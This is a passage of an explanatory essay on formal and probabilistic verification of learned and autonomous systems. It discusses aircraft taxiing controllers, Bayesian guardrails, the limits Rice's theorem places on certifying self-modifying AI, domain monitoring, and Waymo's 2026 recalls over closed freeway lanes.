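Even the 5% figure holds only if the test images resemble those the aircraft will encounter and if errors at successive steps are independent given the aircraft's position. The second condition is doubtful because a tyre mark that causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next. In the extreme case where an error at the centre always continues at the edge, the chance of leaving the taxiway rises to about 86%. The table of errors is the same in both cases because the engineers compiled it from separate images rather than sequences.

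Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) took a different approach to the same taxiing problem in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They trained a second network to generate runway images from the aircraft's position, joined it to the controller and analysed the two as a single function. This avoids the assumption that errors are independent, but the guarantee covers only images the generator can produce, so it excludes puddles if the generator never learned to draw them.

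### Checking the model in a new place

A model built from images of one airport may not fit another. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) include a measure of this uncertainty in the guarantee. They treat the controller and the equations of motion as known, and the camera and network as a black box with random errors.

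The method first estimates the network's error probabilities in the original environment and puts an interval around each one. The resulting model, an interval Markov decision process, represents every system whose probabilities lie within the intervals, and it includes the real system with confidence 1 − α. A model checker then finds the worst case within the intervals. In that case, the system meets its safety requirement with probability at least 1 − β.

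The next step is to collect new data in the environment where the system will operate. Bayesian updating turns these data into probabilities for the new error rates, and 1 − γ is the probability that the new rates lie within the old intervals. The final guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β.

In the taxiing example, suppose engineers at a second airport test 100 images from the edge of the taxiway and find one error, the same rate as before. If they considered every error rate equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true rate there lies within the old interval is about 47%, because 100 images are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The probability would be about 96% with 10 errors in 1,000 images, but about 11% with three errors in 100, in which case the old guarantee would be of little use.

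The original interval probably doesn't cover the error rate at the new airport, but the engineers can widen it. If they allow any error rate up to 5% at the edge, three errors in 100 images imply a 75% probability that the true rate is within the interval. The guarantee is then weaker, because the worst-case chance of leaving the taxiway rises from 5% to about 14%.

A low value of 1 − γ indicates a difference in conditions, which is not necessarily dangerous. If the network makes fewer errors at the new airport than the old interval allows, the value is low even though the aircraft is safer. Engineers have to find out whether the difference makes the aircraft more or less safe.

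Peper and colleagues evaluated the method on two simulated problems, following waypoints and driving a car up a steep hill. They report that it reliably distinguished familiar conditions from shifted ones. The state in the hill problem consists of two numbers, position and velocity. The network estimates only the position, and the controller receives the true velocity. Driving on a city street requires estimating far more, so these results support the logic of the method more than its use in traffic.

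The method also needs the true state for every new observation. At an airport, a precise satellite receiver could supply the aircraft's position. For a car that fails to detect roadworks, somebody has to know from another source that the roadworks were there. The engineers also cannot tell from data collected at the second airport how the network will perform in snow if none fell while they were there.

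### How much of the world to model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a much more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework has three parts: a world model that predicts the consequences of the AI's actions, a safety specification that states which consequences are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may show, for example, that the probability of serious harm is below some limit. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to a programme developing the approach.

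The proposal leaves room for uncertainty about the world even after a proof, since the world model can include several rival theories, with a probability for each. Its supporters argue that an explicit model is easier to criticise than a neural network's parameters, because experts can read it and compare its predictions to measurements. For example, an engineer who had read Jackson's assumptions about the runway could have asked what happens when it is wet.

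*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea of keeping rival theories. Suppose a system starts with a list of theories and updates their probabilities as data arrive. If the true theory is on the list, there is at most a 5% chance that its probability ever falls below a twentieth of its starting value. A guardrail can therefore keep every theory whose probability is still above a twentieth of its starting value, and block any action that is too dangerous according to at least one of them.

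Suppose a car begins with a 1% probability that the lane ahead is closed and lowers it to 0.1% after a few camera frames. That is a tenth of the starting value, so the guardrail still has to treat the lane as possibly closed. This protects well against an unlucky run of evidence, but a car with thousands of theories might hardly be able to move. The guarantee also disappears if the true theory is missing from the list, as it would be in any situation nobody had thought of.

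Andrew Dickson doubts that adequate world models are possible for the most serious risks. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), he argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that applying them to the physical world requires an accurate model and detailed measurements of the starting conditions. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, for example, researchers would need data about the people exposed to it and a model of human biology that does not exist.

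Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be complete if its assumptions are cautious. A bridge engineer assumes a load heavier than any that will cross instead of simulating every lorry. This works when everyone agrees which assumption is cautious. That is much harder to settle for a car, because braking for a possible obstacle can cause a rear-end collision. A cautious model can also include so many possible outcomes that no useful action can be proved safe. The published proofs about vision systems cover narrow tasks with few variables, so they don't yet resolve Dickson's objection.

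Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, leave most of the world out of the proof. They divide a system into a part that forms beliefs and a part that makes decisions, and verify the decisions. They prove, for example, that an aircraft always changes course if it believes another aircraft is on a collision course, but not that its beliefs are correct. The proof is feasible because the decision-making program is small and has explicit beliefs, goals and plans.

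Such a proof could have caught only some of the faults behind Waymo's June 2026 recall over closed freeway lanes. Trying to prove that the car never enters a lane its software has marked as closed could have exposed the excessive priority the software gave to avoiding other hazards. It would have missed the software's failure to recognise construction zones, because the software cannot mark a closure it does not recognise. The method also cannot be used on a single large network that goes from camera images to steering without a separate record of what it has detected.

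Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from the traditional rule that engineers should have a nearly complete understanding of any component on which safety depends. They consider this infeasible for learned components, so they try to rely on such components as little as possible by having a simpler system guard the learned one and override it when necessary. A guard on a chemical plant might read only a pressure gauge, but a guard on a car has to know where the other vehicles are, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this will usually require machine learning.

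They suggest using several kinds of sensor and dividing the operating domain into small parts, each with its own evidence. Their wider method, Assurance 2.0, organises the evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument in which every claim rests on evidence or on other claims. Assessors also have to look for "defeaters", reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong, though the method can't ensure that they find them all. A wet runway would be a defeater for Jackson's assumption about wheels.

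### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics of proof argue that nobody can verify an advanced AI even if its environment is perfectly known. They usually cite a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 about properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

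The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. Suppose a checker could always decide whether a program ever outputs "open the valve". To find out whether some program P stops, an engineer could write a new program that runs P, discards its output, and then outputs "open the valve". The new program gives that output if and only if P stops. The checker would therefore solve Turing's problem, so it cannot exist.

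Rice's theorem implies that no single checker can correctly judge the behavior of every program. It is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe, as mathematicians and engineers have done for compilers and operating-system kernels. A checker can also avoid this limit by answering "don't know" in difficult cases. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as whether a program has fewer than 100 lines.

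Designers can avoid the theorem by restricting the programs they write. A neural network of fixed size does a fixed number of calculations for each input and always stops. Its inputs have a limited number of digits, so a computer could in principle try them all. The practical obstacle is computing time. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that checking simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, so the time required probably grows exponentially in the worst case. They still verified networks with 300 units each for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, but current language models are far larger, with billions of parameters.

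A software agent that runs in a loop, stores notes and writes new programs is closer to the unrestricted programs in Rice's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concludes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify a truly general AI as safe and guarantee that it will stay safe as it modifies itself. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. The mathematical results it uses are well established, so the question is whether they support such a broad conclusion.

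Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI developers could avoid undecidability by building only machines that are guaranteed to stop. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed, finite machine can be checked in principle, although the check may be intractable. He objects that a self-modifying AI could become any of infinitely many finite machines. He applies Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure.

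But a real computer has a fixed amount of memory, which limits the programs it can run. With m bits there are at most 2^m possible states, so a program that runs for more than 2^m steps without stopping has repeated a state and will run forever. Whether all of these programs stop is therefore decidable. However, just 1,000 bits have about 10^301 possible states, so nobody could answer the question by checking every one. This limit is serious in practice, but it comes from the amount of computation required, which a simpler design can reduce.

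The preprint also argues that one AI cannot solve the problem by supervising another, since any adequate supervisor would itself be a general AI in need of a supervisor. This argument doesn't account for the difference between finding a proof and checking one. A program of a few thousand lines can check each step of a proof that a far more capable system took months to find. An AI that accepted changes to itself only with a checked proof of safety could keep changing while staying within its specification. Gumbau Mezquita lists proof-carrying code, which works this way, as a sacrifice of generality, because the AI would have to reject safe changes that it could not prove safe. Developers may well accept that limitation.

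None of these theorems concerns the assumptions K in Zave and Jackson's formula. Even a checker that could decide every question about every program would have no information about whether a particular runway is wet.

### Monitoring the assumptions

Engineers usually deal with doubtful assumptions by restricting the operating domain and monitoring whether the system stays inside that domain during use. An engineer who has a proof only for dry roads can add a rain sensor and make the car stop when it rains. How much this helps depends on how reliably the monitor detects that the car has left the domain.

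Suppose a proof shows that a car fails on at most one trip in a million within its domain. The car leaves the domain on one trip in 1,000, and without a safe response it then fails 10% of the time. With no monitor, it fails on about 101 trips per million. A monitor that detects 99% of departures and always responds safely reduces this to about two, while one that detects only half reduces it to about 51. If the proof instead guaranteed at most one failure in ten million trips within the domain, the last figure would fall only to about 50.

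The 1% of departures that the 99% monitor misses may also be exactly those in which the car fails, which would mean about 11 failures per million instead of two. This is likely when the monitor uses the same camera and network as the planner, because it will not recognise a closed lane that the planner does not recognise.

Several standards deal with parts of this problem. ISO 34503, published in 2023, provides a vocabulary for describing operating domains, including roads, weather, traffic and temporary features such as roadworks. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and calls for developers to track indicators that would show the case's claims to be wrong. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles, including their data and their monitoring after release. ISO 21448 covers the search for unknown hazardous scenarios. These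 documents organise the evidence, but defining a condition such as roadworks does not enable a car to recognise it.

In 2025, a US National Academies committee reached a similar view of the wider field, finding that machine learning and safety engineering have developed with different aims and methods, and that existing safety standards do not fit components whose behaviour comes from data. Its research agenda includes better ways to describe operating conditions and to detect inputs outside them. The committee saw benefits in using learned components in safety-critical systems, so it called for research and new standards rather than a ban.

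### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's 2026 recalls over closed lanes involved an operating limit that was hard to monitor. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in April, and cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into a closed lane from the lane beside it in May.

| Period in 2026 | Entries | What Waymo did next |
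|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 cars and updated their software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Changed its operations on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed recall 26E086 |

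The first remedy apparently did not cover how the cars entered construction zones in May. A list of planned ramp closures can keep a car off a ramp, but a car already on the freeway may have to recognise a row of cones. The June update addressed recognition directly. It also made cars slow down "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone", the filing says. The slowdown cannot work when the car fails to detect the zone, and that failure was one of the two causes of the recall.

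Waymo also added protection that did not rely entirely on the car's own perception. It changed its operations to identify planned construction zones and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and all cars capable of driving without a human had the new software by 29 June. Three months later, cars began entering construction zones again. Public accounts do not say how many closures the cars passed correctly in between, so the update may have reduced how often this happened without eliminating it.

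Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, calls the 6 November change a software update, whereas Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) describes a change to the operating scope. It may have been both, since software normally enforces the operating scope. Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes closed with cones.

The three cars that entered closed lanes in three days after the change probably entered the same closure, so they are weak evidence that the change made matters worse, even though eight entries in 37 days is an average of only about 0.65 in three days. Five cars had also entered closed lanes on one day in April, and seven on one day in May. Every Waymo that reaches a badly recognised closure may enter it, so the number of closures is a better measure than the number of cars. A single closure after the change is too little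 evidence to estimate the change's effect, but it is enough to show that the limit did not keep cars out of closed lanes.

The dates in the public record are also inconsistent. In The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, a spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dates an incident with three cars to 5 November, while Waymo's recall filing dates three entries to 9 November. These could be separate incidents, or one of the dates could be wrong. An incident on 5 November cannot be evidence against a restriction introduced the next day. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports the DMV's statement that the November incidents happened "despite a prior restriction" and after the corrections that followed the May incidents. It does not specify which restriction the DMV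 meant.

When the DMV imposed its freeway ban on 11 November, it also cited an incident on 6 November, when a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. According to Rivers, the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. A rolling roadblock like this has no cones and moves with the traffic. It may not appear in a closure schedule, so a car has to recognise it from how the police cars are driving.

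Waymo's cars therefore could not reliably follow the limit "stay out of closed lanes", at least in some closures. "Stay off freeways" is much easier to follow, because a map and a satellite position are normally enough to tell whether a road is a freeway. Regulators can also check compliance from the cars' location records. As of late November, this wider limit was the only remedy in force under recall 26E086.

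The wider limit takes faster routes away from passengers, and it does not cover closed lanes on ordinary streets, where Waymo's cars still operate. A car that misreads cones on a freeway may also misread them on a street, though probably at a lower speed. Waymo reported no collisions in the closed-lane incidents that led to the November recall.

Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. CBS News reports that Waymo will continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. The specialists can record closures that the software misses, which gives the engineers an independent check on what the software detects. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 300 closures with no recorded misses, counting repeated passes of the same closure only once, to show with 95% confidence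 that the software fails at fewer than 1% of closures.
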